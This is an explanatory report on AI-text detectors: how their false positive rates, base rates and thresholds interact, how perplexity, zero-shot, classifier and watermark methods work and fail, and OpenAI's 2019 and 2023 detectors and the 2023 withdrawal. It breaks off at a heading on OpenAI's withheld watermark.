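# Releasing AI Detectors with Known Error Rates: Harms and Incentives

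## What is an AI-text detector, and what does its error rate mean?

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, wrote a given piece of text. Most detectors analyze only the finished text, with no record of who typed it or when, so they have to infer its origin from its style. They usually report the result as a percentage or as a label such as "likely AI-written". Detectors existed before ChatGPT, but they became mass-market products only after its release in November 2022 gave students easy access to fluent machine-written prose.

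A few detectors come from AI developers, the companies that build text-generating models. OpenAI offered the public a free detector for just under six months in 2023. Schools and universities mostly buy from detection vendors such as Turnitin, GPTZero, Pangram and Copyleaks, which don't build the leading models. Researchers have also published detectors that anyone can download for free.

People use AI-text detectors when they receive writing and have to decide whether to trust it. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) mentions product reviews and school assignments, and publishers run detectors too. Teachers are the most visible users. Surveys differ on how many use detectors, but *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which two thirds of American teachers used them regularly. Turnitin's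 detector processed 38 million submissions in its first six weeks, according to Campus Technology's *Turnitin* (2023).

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A detector bases its percentage or label on a score, which is higher for text that looks more machine-made. It flags a text if the score reaches a threshold. Jabarian and Imas define the error rates as conditional probabilities. The false positive rate is the probability that the detector flags a text, given that a human wrote it. The false negative rate is the probability that the detector doesn't flag a text, given that AI wrote it. The true positive rate is the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags, or one minus the false negative rate.

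Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but lets more AI text through. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports that Fast-DetectGPT, a free detector, flagged 47.3% of the human-written texts in a standard test collection at a threshold of 0.25, 23.2% at 0.5 and 1.7% at 0.95. A detector's false positive rate therefore means little unless the threshold is also given. Turnitin's vice-president of AI said, in a statement carried by Times Higher Education's *'Inconsistent' AI detection 'should prompt assessment rethink'*, that the company accepts missing some AI-written text in order to keep false positives under 1%, and that it does not report scores below 20%.

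### Three senses of "known error rate"

When people say a company released a detector "with a known error rate", they may mean any of three things, and the company's blame differs in each.

The simplest case is a detector whose maker publishes its error rate. When OpenAI released its detector, it said the tool correctly flagged 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. Turnitin reports much lower false positive rates. In *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection*, its chief product officer, Chechitelli, gives a rate of under 1% for whole documents and about 4% for single sentences. The document figure covers only documents that the tool scores at 20% AI writing or more, a condition people often omit when they repeat the figure.

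A second sense covers errors that contradict what the maker claims. Montclair State University's *Automatic Detection of AI Writing* reports that Turnitin acknowledged its error rate might be higher than it had first suggested. Chambers and Kelley describe two writers who ran their own work through several popular detectors and got false positive rates well above the advertised ones, though two people's prose is a small sample. Such contradictions are harder to establish than they look. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) contrasts vendors' claims of under 1% with its own finding that Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9% of research abstracts from 2023 to 2025, but some of those abstracts may well have been written with AI. Neither detector flagged any of 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which could not have been. That result is compatible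 with a false positive rate of up to about 1%, so it doesn't contradict the vendors' claim for this kind of writing.

Errors that are rare on average can still do harm when they are common for some writers or when the tool runs on many texts. In an extreme case of uneven error, *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that a public detector trained on English flagged 81.4% of human-written passages in Kazakh and tended to score them as more machine-like than the machine-written ones. An average over English essays would not reveal this. Harm can also be foreseeable when the maker's stated error rate is accurate. Vanderbilt University (2023) applied Turnitin's stated 1% false positive rate to the 75,000 papers it had submitted in 2022, which gives around 750 papers wrongly labeled as partly AI-written.

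### What a flag is worth

A teacher looking at a flagged essay wants to know how likely it is that AI wrote it. Neither error rate gives that probability, because both are calculated from essays whose origin is already known, while the teacher has to infer the origin from the flag.

If AI wrote 200 of 1,000 student essays, a detector with the rates reported in OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) would flag 26% of the AI essays (52) and 9% of the human essays (72). Only 42% of those 124 flags would be correct, so most of the flagged students would have written their own essays.

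The 42% is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged texts that are AI-written. It depends on the base rate, the share of all checked texts that are AI-written, which was 20% here. If AI had written half of the 1,000 essays instead, the same detector would flag 130 AI essays and 45 human ones, and 74% of its flags would be right. The percentage rises because there are more AI essays to flag correctly and fewer human essays to flag by mistake.

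The likelihood ratio measures how strong a flag is as evidence, independent of the base rate. It is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, in this case 26/9, or about 2.9. This detector is therefore about 2.9 times as likely to flag an AI-written essay as a human-written one. Multiplying the base rate, written as odds, by this ratio gives the odds that a flagged essay is AI-written. With 200 AI essays and 800 human ones, the base-rate odds are 0.25. Multiplying by 2.9 gives odds of about 0.72, or a probability of 42%, as before.

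By comparison, an illustrative detector that flags 85% of AI text and 1% of human text has a likelihood ratio of 85. The table shows the share of each detector's flags that are correct at three base rates.

| Share of essays written by AI | Rates of 26% and 9% (ratio 2.9) | Rates of 85% and 1% (ratio 85) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 46% |
| 20% | 42% | 96% |
| 50% | 74% | 99% |

Most of the gain comes from the lower false positive rate. Flagging 85% of AI text instead of 26% multiplies the ratio by a little over three, while flagging 1% of human text instead of 9% multiplies it by nine. Even so, where AI use is very rare, more than half of the better detector's flags are wrong. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a detector whose ratio falls between these two, which flags 95% of AI essays and 5% of human ones. About 16% of its flags are right when AI wrote 1% of the essays, and 95%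 are right when AI wrote half.

When the weaker detector doesn't flag an essay, that is only very slight evidence that the student didn't use AI. It leaves 876 of the original 1,000 essays unflagged, and 148 of those are AI-written. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a student used AI from 20% to 17%.

In practice, nobody knows the base rate. Turnitin reported in spring 2023 that 3.5% of submissions were at least 80% AI-written. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on the essays that applicants sent to an American public policy master's program in 2025, and it flagged 29% of them. With these figures as base rates, a flag from the weaker detector would be right 9% of the time in the first setting and 55% in the second. Both figures come from detectors, so they include the detectors' errors, and they cover different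 years and very different kinds of writing, but they show how wide the plausible range is.

Turnitin has written of its detector that "if we say there's AI writing, we're very sure there is", and supports this with a false positive rate under 1%. But this is a claim about positive predictive value, which a false positive rate alone cannot establish. The claim would be true if the detector had a high true positive rate and AI writing were common, but it could easily be false in a class where almost nobody uses AI. People can also misread a result such as "98% AI-generated". Schnell points out that the number might be a transformed score or the estimated fraction of AI-like sentences in the text, and that it could be the probability that AI wrote the essay only if someone had built in an assumption about the base rate.

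### Small rates over many essays

A detector with a 1% false positive rate wrongly flags an average of one in every hundred human-written essays. If the errors are independent, a student who submits 40 honest essays has a 33% chance (1 − 0.99^40) of at least one false flag. At OpenAI's 9% rate, the chance would be 98%. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives a rate of approximately 1 in 10,000, at which the chance would be 0.4%.

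Universities have made the same calculation on a larger scale. In a Bloomberg test, GPTZero and Copyleaks wrongly flagged 1 to 2% of 500 essays. Northern Illinois University applies the 1% rate to the 2.235 million first-time college students in the United States, assuming each writes ten essays, and gets more than 220,000 false flags from a single year's intake. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) reports that Washington State University, also using 1%, estimated almost 1,500 false flags in one term from nearly 150,000 assignments. That estimate is somewhat too high if it applies the rate to every assignment, because only human-written work can be falsely flagged. If AI had written a fifth of the assignments, the figure would be nearer 1,200.

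The 33% figure assumes that each essay has the same, independent chance of being falsely flagged. That assumption is doubtful because a detector responds to features of the prose, and a person's habits of vocabulary and sentence structure carry over from one essay to the next. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, defines each student's false positive rate as the chance that the detector flags a text drawn from that student's way of writing, and the published rate as an average over students. Karr and colleagues call detector errors "structured, not random" because they found that scores rise with the share of long words and academic vocabulary, although their correlations pool original abstracts with AI rewrites.

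How much this matters varies with the setting. The application essays that Isley and colleagues studied allow a rough check, because applicants submitted about five each and the 2020 essays predate ChatGPT. When the researchers counted both "AI" and "mixed" labels as flags, GPTZero flagged 0.8% of the 2020 essays and at least one essay from 4.0% of applicants. If errors were independent across five essays, 3.9% of applicants would have at least one essay flagged, so the false flags were hardly concentrated among particular applicants. However, these applicants were all applying to one graduate program and probably wrote more alike than students at a large public university do.

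When a detector's errors are concentrated on certain people, its average false positive rate doesn't show who they are. Suppose 100 students each write 40 essays without AI. Ninety-five of them never trigger the detector, and five write in a style that triggers it one time in five. The average false positive rate is still 1%, and the 4,000 essays still produce about 40 false flags, but these all fall on five students, about eight each. Fewer students are falsely flagged than if the errors were independent, but those five are almost certain to be flagged repeatedly.

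Repeated flags then make the accusation look stronger than it is. A teacher who trusts the published 85% detection rate and 1% false positive rate would give each flag a likelihood ratio of 85. Two flags on the same student would give a combined ratio of 85 × 85, or 7,225, which the teacher would take as close to proof. For any of the five students, the false positive rate is 20%, so the true ratio is 4.25 for one flag and about 18 for two.

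Using a second detector has a similar problem. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. If the detectors had erred independently, about three essays at most would have been flagged by all seven, but 18 were.

### Why "accuracy" hides the problem

Companies often advertise a detector's accuracy, the share of all texts it classifies correctly. Chambers and Kelley mention vendors' claims of up to 99.6%. Accuracy combines the two error rates in proportions that depend on the test set, so it can be misleading. In the batch of 1,000 essays with 200 by AI, the detector with OpenAI's rates classifies 52 AI essays and 728 human essays correctly, for an accuracy of 78%, while a program that never flagged anything would score 80%.

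Two detectors with the same accuracy can also wrongly flag human text at very different rates. On a test set that is half AI-written, a detector that flags 80% of AI text and no human text is 90% accurate. A detector that flags all AI text and 20% of human text has the same accuracy, but it flags one in five honest students.

Jabarian and Imas add that published accuracy claims are hard to verify because they often rely on private data and a single threshold. They propose setting the highest false positive rate an institution will tolerate, say 0.5%, adjusting each detector's threshold to meet that cap, and then comparing how much AI text each one still flags. The cap holds for the texts used to set it, so the choice of texts matters. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 public detectors with their off-the-shelf settings on academic manuscripts that non-native English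 speakers wrote before ChatGPT. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

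## How do detectors decide, and why do they make mistakes?

The 13 detectors that Park and colleagues tested gave such different results partly because they measure different things. The researchers sort them into three families: token statistics, zero-shot methods and trained classifiers. All of them look for features that are more common in AI writing than in human writing. People's writing has those features too, so each method tends to mistake certain kinds of human writing for AI writing.

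### Token statistics

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A detector can feed an existing text to a language model and record how probable each token was, given the tokens before it.

Perplexity condenses these probabilities into one number, the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability of each token. If every token in a text had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4, as if each token had been picked from four equally likely options. Low perplexity means predictable text, which the detector treats as a sign of AI. Other detectors in this family use the rank of each token in the model's list of candidates, or how evenly the model spread its probability among them.

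Detectors often measure a text's perplexity with a different model from the one suspected of writing it. In *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, Hao (2026) used GPT-2 to measure essays from OpenAI models as recent as GPT-5, because most newer models don't allow a direct calculation of perplexity. Hao also recorded how perplexity varied from sentence to sentence, including the minimum, the maximum and the percentiles in between. Detectors use this variation on the theory that people mix predictable and surprising sentences more than AI does.

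These methods mistake predictable, uniform prose for AI writing. Writing that sticks to common words and standard academic phrases will have low perplexity, and so may a well-known text that the measuring model saw during training. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) suspected that memorization of training text had distorted the scores of human-written news articles in their tests.

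The four token-statistics detectors in Park and colleagues' study flagged at least 99.8% of the manuscripts from before ChatGPT as AI-written. The researchers had converted every detector's raw output to a scale from 0 to 1 and applied a threshold of 0.5 to all of them, and a higher threshold might have worked much better. But the study included no AI-written texts, so it can't show whether any threshold would have separated them from human-written ones.

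### Zero-shot methods

Prose about some subjects is more predictable than prose about others, whoever writes it. Zero-shot detectors, which are not trained on labeled examples, try to correct for this by comparing the text's probability with a baseline.

DetectGPT makes many slightly altered versions of a passage and compares their probabilities with the original's. Model-written text tends to sit near a local peak in probability, so most changes make it less probable, while changes to human writing have a less consistent effect. Fast-DetectGPT skips the rewriting and compares the text's tokens with alternatives the model could have produced at the same points. Binoculars uses two language models and divides the text's perplexity under one of them by a measure of how far the two models' predictions diverge on that text.

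Four of the six zero-shot detectors in Park and colleagues' study, including Binoculars, flagged fewer than 1% of the old manuscripts. The other two, Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+, flagged 25.2% and 19.9%. The low rates are encouraging, although a detector that rarely flags anything would also achieve them.

Zero-shot methods mistake human prose for AI text when it is close to what a model would have written, as carefully polished prose can be. Park and colleagues used manuscripts from an editing company to compare each author's draft with the version revised by a native-speaking editor. The company allowed its editors to use AI only to catch mechanical errors. After editing, the false positive rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6% for Fast-DetectGPT and from 19.9% to 27.3% for LastDE+.

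### Trained classifiers

To build a classifier, a developer collects texts labeled as human or AI and trains a program to tell them apart. Hao describes two ways to do this. The developer can choose measurable features, such as perplexity or vocabulary, and have the program learn how to weigh them. Or the developer can fine-tune a language model such as RoBERTa on the raw texts, so that it learns which patterns to use. Fine-tuned models are usually slightly more accurate on text like their training data, but it is hard to tell why they flagged a text, and their accuracy can fall sharply on new assignments or genres.

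Some of the cues detectors use are habits of phrasing. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) mentions AI models' tendency to use the construction "this isn't [X], it's [Y]" and the word "quietly". People also use both, some of them often.

A classifier can therefore flag human writing that resembles the AI half of its training data, or that is unlike anything in the human half. Of the three classifiers in Park and colleagues' study, RoBERTa flagged 93.1% of the old manuscripts, RADAR 88.3% and MAGE 16.7%. Professional editing lowered MAGE's rate to 7.6%, but the same edits raised Fast-DetectGPT's. Since a human wrote both versions, the detectors must have been responding to style. But style explains only part of the scores, because the amount of editing accounted for at most about 4% of the variation in how far the scores moved.

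Some people skip detectors and ask a chatbot whether AI wrote an essay. Hao calls this highly unreliable, with high rates of both false positives and false negatives.

### Unfamiliar, short and mixed texts

Scores are well calibrated if they match actual frequencies, so that AI wrote about 90% of the texts that score 90%. Calibration depends on the texts used to set the scale. Suppose a vendor sets its threshold so that 1% of human-written news articles exceed it, and a school then uses the detector on lab reports. If the scores of human-written lab reports follow the same bell curve but shifted one standard deviation higher, the false positive rate will be about 9% for lab reports, though still 1% for news articles.

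New AI models cause a different problem, which Hao's experiment isolates. Hao generated 400 essays with each of seven OpenAI models, using two prompts from the GRE, the American graduate admissions test, and trained a separate classifier for each model. Hao compared the classifiers by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

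Each classifier did very well on the model it was trained on. Classifiers for GPT-4 and four related models also scored above 0.8 on one another's essays, but they generally did poorly on o4-mini and GPT-5. A classifier trained on essays from all seven models did well on each. Every test used the same 100 human essays, so a classifier that did worse on a new model did so because it gave the AI essays lower scores. An outdated classifier therefore misses more AI text but doesn't necessarily flag more human writing. False positives become more common when the human writing is unlike the training data. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) note in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* that detectors of this type do poorly in languages they weren't trained on, as the public detector did in Kazakh.

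Short passages are hard to classify for any method that averages evidence over many tokens. If the tokens' scores are roughly independent, a text must be four times as long to halve the random error in its average. In Hao's extreme case of a single word, the question of who wrote it has no meaningful answer.

Mixed authorship is hard to detect for a related reason. When a student writes half of an essay and AI writes the rest, a single score blends the two. Sentences can be scored separately, but they are short, and Turnitin's detector wrongly flags them more often than whole documents. It is also unclear how a detector should classify a student's paragraph that AI has reorganized, or an AI draft that a student has reworked. Hao concludes that no generally applicable method can reliably identify such texts.

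### Why there is no source to check

Since around 2000, long before ChatGPT, teachers have used plagiarism checkers such as Turnitin's, which compare essays with databases of web pages, publications and earlier student work. When the software finds a match, the teacher can open the source and compare the two passages. If the student quoted the source properly, or the match is a common phrase, the teacher can see that.

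An AI flag doesn't give the teacher a source to compare with the essay, because an AI-written essay is usually a new composition that doesn't closely match anything in a database. The student can't rebut the flag by showing that the essay differs from a source, since the detector hasn't identified one. A second detector may give a different result, but the teacher still won't know which is right.

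AI developers could in principle supply the missing source by storing everything their models write and letting others search it, but Dathathri and colleagues point out that keeping a record of all users' interactions raises privacy concerns. Hao describes a narrower version for standardized tests, where the questions are fixed in advance. The testing organization generates perhaps 200 AI essays for each question and checks candidates' essays for substantial overlap with them. An examiner can then compare the actual passages, but the method is impractical when there are many questions or they keep changing.

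### Is there a limit to detection?

Better engineering could fix some of these faults. Sadasivan and colleagues asked how well the best possible detector could do, given how similar human and AI writing are. They measured similarity by total variation distance (TV). *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the field, defines TV as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any one set of texts. TV is 0 if human and AI writing have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap.

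The link to detection is simple. The texts that a detector flags are themselves a set, so the difference between its true and false positive rates can't exceed TV. The true positive rate is therefore at most the false positive rate plus TV, and it can never exceed 1. Taking the area under this upper limit gives the theorem:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. With a 1% false positive rate, the detector could catch at most 21% of AI texts. Catching 90% at that rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

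The theorem holds for any two distributions, so it also applies when comparing a single person's writing with AI writing. If a student's prose resembles AI's and the TV between them is 0.7, a detector that flags 85% of AI texts must also flag at least 15% of the student's work, however well the detector is built.

Sadasivan and colleagues also argued that detection will get harder because better models will imitate people more closely, which would shrink TV. This is an assumption, and they acknowledge that TV is extremely hard to estimate for real text. Their evidence was that larger models came closer to the target distribution, both in a toy language and among versions of GPT-2. Modern chatbots may not follow this pattern, because developers train them to give answers that people rate highly, not to match the full range of human writing. Dathathri and colleagues note that such training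 can make a model's output less varied, and less varied output could be easier to recognize.

The theorem also doesn't show that the detectors now on sale are bad. It lets us work out a minimum TV from a detector's test results. If a detector flagged 95% of AI texts and 1% of human texts in a large, fair test, TV for those kinds of text would be at least 0.94.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the limit for a single text is too pessimistic when more writing from the same source is available. Their example is a Twitter account that may be a bot. As posts accumulate, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of human posts and collections of AI posts approaches 1 exponentially fast, unless human and AI writing are exactly alike. By their formula, halving the TV for a single sample roughly quadruples the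 number of samples needed.

Suppose a weak test flags 60% of AI posts and 40% of human posts. Its result on a single post is nearly useless. But on 100 independent posts from one account, it would flag more than half about 97% of the time if the account were a bot, and about 2% of the time if it were a person.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on real text. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when they gave it two passages from the same source instead of one. The AUROC of existing detectors from OpenAI and ZeroGPT rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as passages became longer. This is good evidence that more text helps detectors, though the models are now several years old.

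The reply is much less helpful to a teacher with one essay. Essays by one student share habits of style, and sentences within an essay share a topic, so neither are independent samples. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to dependent samples and found that detection then requires more of them. All the samples must also come from the same source, but a student may write one essay alone and the next with AI.

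A bigger difficulty is that the theorem describes an ideal detector with an exact model of how this particular person writes, while real detectors compare a text with human writing in general. If a student's natural style looks machine-made by that standard, checking more of their essays will make the false result look more certain, as it did for the five repeatedly flagged students in the earlier example.

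### How a watermark test differs

Sadasivan and colleagues note that their limit may not matter for watermarked text, because a watermark can raise TV close to 1. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, sorts the available techniques into five groups: watermarking, structural marking, metadata, logging and detection from the text alone. The first four depend on the AI provider to mark or record the text.

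Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text, to comply with EU law. Its method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind and Google already used in Gemini. Anthropic gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", where the next word could equally well be "overcast" or "grey". Normally the model uses a random number to choose between them. With a watermark, it uses a secret key and the few preceding words instead. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether the words match the key.

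SynthID-Text combines the key with the previous four tokens to produce a seed, and uses the seed to give every candidate token a series of values, each 0 or 1. It then chooses the next token through a tournament. In a three-round version, it draws eight candidates from the model's usual probabilities and pairs them off. The candidate with the higher first value wins each pair, with ties broken at random. The second round compares the four winners in pairs by their second values, and the third compares the last two by their third values. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds in their experiments.

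To test a text, the detector uses the key to recalculate the values of the text's tokens, then averages them. Watermarked text should average above one half, because tokens with 1s were more likely to be chosen when the text was generated. The detector doesn't need to run the language model or analyze the writing style.

The false positive rate can be calculated because a person writing without the key can't favor the ones. The values in their text should behave like coin tosses, however formal or repetitive the prose. In a simplified watermark with one value per word, 200 human-written words would have 100 ones on average, and would have 117 or more about 1% of the time. A developer that wanted a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 could set the threshold at 127. It wouldn't need any human essays to do this, and the rate wouldn't depend on the writer's first language.

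*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Meta's watermark, gives the exact calculation for a related scheme. The key assigns each token a number R between 0 and 1, and the detector adds up −ln(1 − R) over the text. Without a watermark, the total for T tokens follows a known curve, the gamma distribution with shape T, so the developer can look up the threshold for any false positive rate.

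### When the calculated rate fails

The calculation assumes that the values are independent and that the detector uses a score with a known distribution. Repeated phrases break the first assumption because the same words in the same context always get the same values, so a well-designed detector counts them only once. SynthID-Text has an optional scoring method that breaks the second assumption by learning from examples how to combine the values. Sander and colleagues rejected this method for their comparison because it offers no guaranteed false positive rate and did badly on unfamiliar text. They were promoting a rival watermark and couldn't reproduce Google's results with the learned method, but neither fact affects their objection about the guarantee.

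*Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) also shows that testing a text for more keys produces more chance matches. If a school checked an essay for ten companies' watermarks, each with a 1% false positive rate, a human-written essay would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one match.

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 5.4% for SynthID, and one of the wrongly flagged samples was a standard typing-test sentence. A single sentence contains so few values that their average can easily stray from one half by chance, so a threshold that suits long texts may be too low for it. Neither of Anthropic's two public explanations gives a false positive rate for its detector.

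### Short and factual texts

A watermark can only be added where the model has a choice of tokens. Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", where the only right continuation is "Mathematica", so the key cannot affect the choice. The same applies to much computer code. This freedom of choice is called entropy, and it is high when the model gives many tokens a reasonable probability and close to zero when one token is nearly certain. Sander and colleagues prove that the expected signal in their basic scheme grows at least in proportion to the text's total entropy.

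The simplified watermark shows how length and entropy combine. Suppose it raises the share of ones to 60% in loose prose but only to 52.5% in factual prose, where the model can choose freely between words a quarter as often.

| Words tested | Ones needed to flag (about 1% false positives) | Loose prose detected | Factual prose detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34 | 16% | 2% |
| 200 | 117 | 69% | 5% |
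| 800 | 434 | over 99% | 17% |

SynthID-Text gets more evidence from each token than the detector in this example does, but the pattern is the same. When the threshold is adjusted for length, the detector misses AI writing in short and factual texts, while its false positive rate stays at about 1%. Dathathri and colleagues also describe a detector that gives no answer when the evidence is unclear, which keeps both error rates low on the texts it does judge.

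### What a positive result proves

Even a watermark test with a tiny false positive rate can only show that a model processed a text, while most teachers want to know whether the student cheated. Anthropic states that its watermark can't distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". If a student asks Claude to fix only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words remain the student's, and there may be too few corrections to detect. If the student writes an essay in Korean and asks Claude to translate it, the result carries a watermark because Claude chooses every English word, although the argument is entirely the student's. The test would correctly detect that Claude had processed the text, but a teacher who read the result as proof of cheating could still be wrong.

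Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a detected mark as "not fully conclusive". Puccetti warns that marks can also be forged. Someone can alter a marked text while leaving the mark in place, so that the provider's model appears to have written words it never wrote. The calculated false positive rate doesn't account for such forgeries, because it covers only matches that arise by chance.

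A negative result proves even less. Anthropic's key can't identify text from another company's model. Its detector, which only selected organizations can use so far, may also miss passages that are short or mixed with other writing. Rewriting the text can defeat both watermark tests and style-based detectors.

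## What has OpenAI released, withdrawn and withheld?

OpenAI has built some detectors that judge style and others that test for a watermark. It released two style-based detectors for text, in 2019 and 2023, and withdrew the second within six months. It had a text watermark ready by about mid-2023 but did not announce the release of one until October 2026, when EU law required AI providers to mark their text.

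### A detector for GPT-2

OpenAI's first detector was for text generated by GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. The company initially published only a small version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. When it released the full model that November, it also released the detector, a copy of the language model RoBERTa fine-tuned to distinguish GPT-2's output from the kind of web pages GPT-2 had learned from.

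OpenAI put the detection rate at about 95%. It wrote that this was too low for the detector to be used alone, and that people should combine it with metadata, human judgment and public education. This figure does not determine the false positive rate. If it is the accuracy on a test set that was half machine-written, the detector could have flagged anything from 0% to 10% of the human texts.

OpenAI meant the detector for researchers studying one model, but it stayed online, and people later tried it on ChatGPT's prose. In December 2022 Darren Hick, a philosophy professor at Furman University in South Carolina, ran a suspicious student essay through the detector and got a score of 99.9%. The student then admitted using ChatGPT. One correct result is little evidence of how well the detector worked in general on text from a model it had not been trained on.

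### The classifier of January 2023

OpenAI released its second detector on 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. Anyone could paste text into a free web page and get a verdict. OpenAI called it "significantly more reliable" than its first detector on text from recent models.

To train its classifier, OpenAI collected human-written texts and split each into a prompt and a response. It then had its own and other companies' language models respond to the same prompts. The classifier learned from these pairs of human and AI responses on the same topic. The human texts came from sources such as the data used to train OpenAI's models and answers that people had written to demonstrate good responses, but OpenAI didn't mention student essays.

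OpenAI measured the classifier's published rates, 26% of AI-written texts flagged and 9% of human-written ones, on what it called a "challenge set" of English texts. In machine learning, the term usually means a collection of deliberately difficult examples, so the classifier may have caught more AI text and flagged fewer people on everyday writing. It may also have done worse on some kinds of writing, since OpenAI warned that it was sometimes extremely confident in wrong answers about text very unlike its training data. OpenAI didn't describe the challenge set in its announcement, so a school couldn't tell whether the classifier would do better or worse on its own students' essays. The earlier calculation that 42% of flags were right shows what the published rates imply, and doesn't estimate what happened in classrooms.

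The 9% false positive rate is high for a tool that OpenAI had tuned to avoid false positives. OpenAI had adjusted the threshold on the web page so that the tool labeled a text "likely AI-written" only when the classifier was very confident. Raising the threshold can't prevent false positives when the classifier gives human-written text the highest confidence scores.

OpenAI listed six limitations of the classifier. It was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, roughly 170 words. It sometimes mislabeled longer texts too, and it sometimes confidently labeled human writing as AI-written. It did much worse in languages other than English and was unreliable on code. It couldn't judge highly predictable text, such as a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which is the same whoever writes it. People could edit AI text to evade detection, and OpenAI was unsure whether detectors would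 keep an advantage over time. The classifier was also poorly calibrated on text unlike its training data.

The list was frank, but it left out people who write in English as a second language. OpenAI had warned about text in other languages, which is a separate problem. A few months later, Liang and colleagues published an experiment that found very high false positive rates for people writing in English as a second language.

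OpenAI told users that the classifier "should not be used as a primary decision-making tool" and should only complement other ways of identifying a text's source. It didn't name those other ways or explain how much weight to give a flag relative to them. The advice was little help to a teacher who had only the essay and the label.

OpenAI said it released the tool "to get feedback on whether imperfect tools like this one are useful". It set up a feedback form for teachers, students, parents and others, and said it was talking to American educators. Such feedback can show whether people like a tool, but it is a poor way to measure false positives, because a teacher who sees a flag often never learns for certain who wrote the essay.

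OpenAI's announcement of its AI text detector doesn't call the tool unsuitable for student essays, although The Decoder's *OpenAI discontinues its AI text detector due to lack of accuracy* states that OpenAI had explicitly done so. OpenAI listed academic dishonesty, automated misinformation campaigns and chatbots that pose as people as problems that good classifiers could help with. It also acknowledged that classifiers have limits in the classroom. A teacher could reasonably have concluded that checking essays was an intended use, so long as the detector's result wasn't the main evidence.

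There is little public evidence of how teachers used this classifier. Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023) describes universities as having "hugely embraced" detectors in general, and reports Turnitin's statement that its product had checked 65 million essays in three months. This shows strong demand at the time, but not how many teachers pasted essays into OpenAI's free page or how many ignored the warning there.

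### The withdrawal

OpenAI took the classifier offline on 20 July 2023, 170 days after releasing it. A note added to the January post cited "its low rate of accuracy". The change attracted little attention at first, and Times Higher Education covered it on 26 July.

As The Decoder pointed out, OpenAI had known about the low accuracy all along. The note contained no new measurements. Low accuracy is a good reason to withdraw a detector, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI withdrew this one in July after publishing the same error rates in January. OpenAI didn't say why, but the feedback may have been discouraging, or the classifier may have done worse on newer models.

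Another possible explanation is political. On 21 July, the day after the date in the note, the White House announced voluntary safety commitments by OpenAI and six other AI companies. One was to develop ways for users to tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated. OpenAI's withdrawal note described this commitment in almost the same words.

Whoever wrote the note probably had the commitments in mind, because the two share wording, but that doesn't show that the commitments caused the withdrawal. The commitments covered sound and images, so OpenAI could have kept a weak text classifier online without breaking them. Perhaps the company wanted to remove an embarrassing product before promising better ones, but it may equally have made two separate decisions and reported them together.

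Toby Walsh, an AI professor at UNSW Sydney, was quoted in Times Higher Education arguing that if the company that builds the chatbots gives up on detecting them, despite its inside information, there is probably no hope for outsiders such as Turnitin. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI's classifier used hardly any inside information. It was a language model fine-tuned to classify finished text from many companies' systems, and a vendor with enough examples could build the same thing. OpenAI's advantage over outsiders was its control over how ChatGPT chooses words, which a watermark uses but this classifier didn't. The failure shows only that one well-resourced attempt at style-based detection went badly in early 2023, so later detectors have to be judged on their own test results.

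Six weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI published advice for teachers in which its answer to whether AI detectors work began "In short, no". OpenAI wrote that no detector, including its own, had reliably distinguished AI writing from human writing. It said that a detector it had tried to train had labeled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated. It also reported signs that detectors could disproportionately affect students who were learning English or whose writing was formulaic or concise.

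The Shakespeare example is memorable, but it is a poor guide to how often the detector would flag a student. The remark about language learners matters more because it added a risk missing from the January list. But it came after the classifier had been public for almost six months, and people who had used it in the spring had no particular reason to go back and read it.

### The watermark OpenAI kept back

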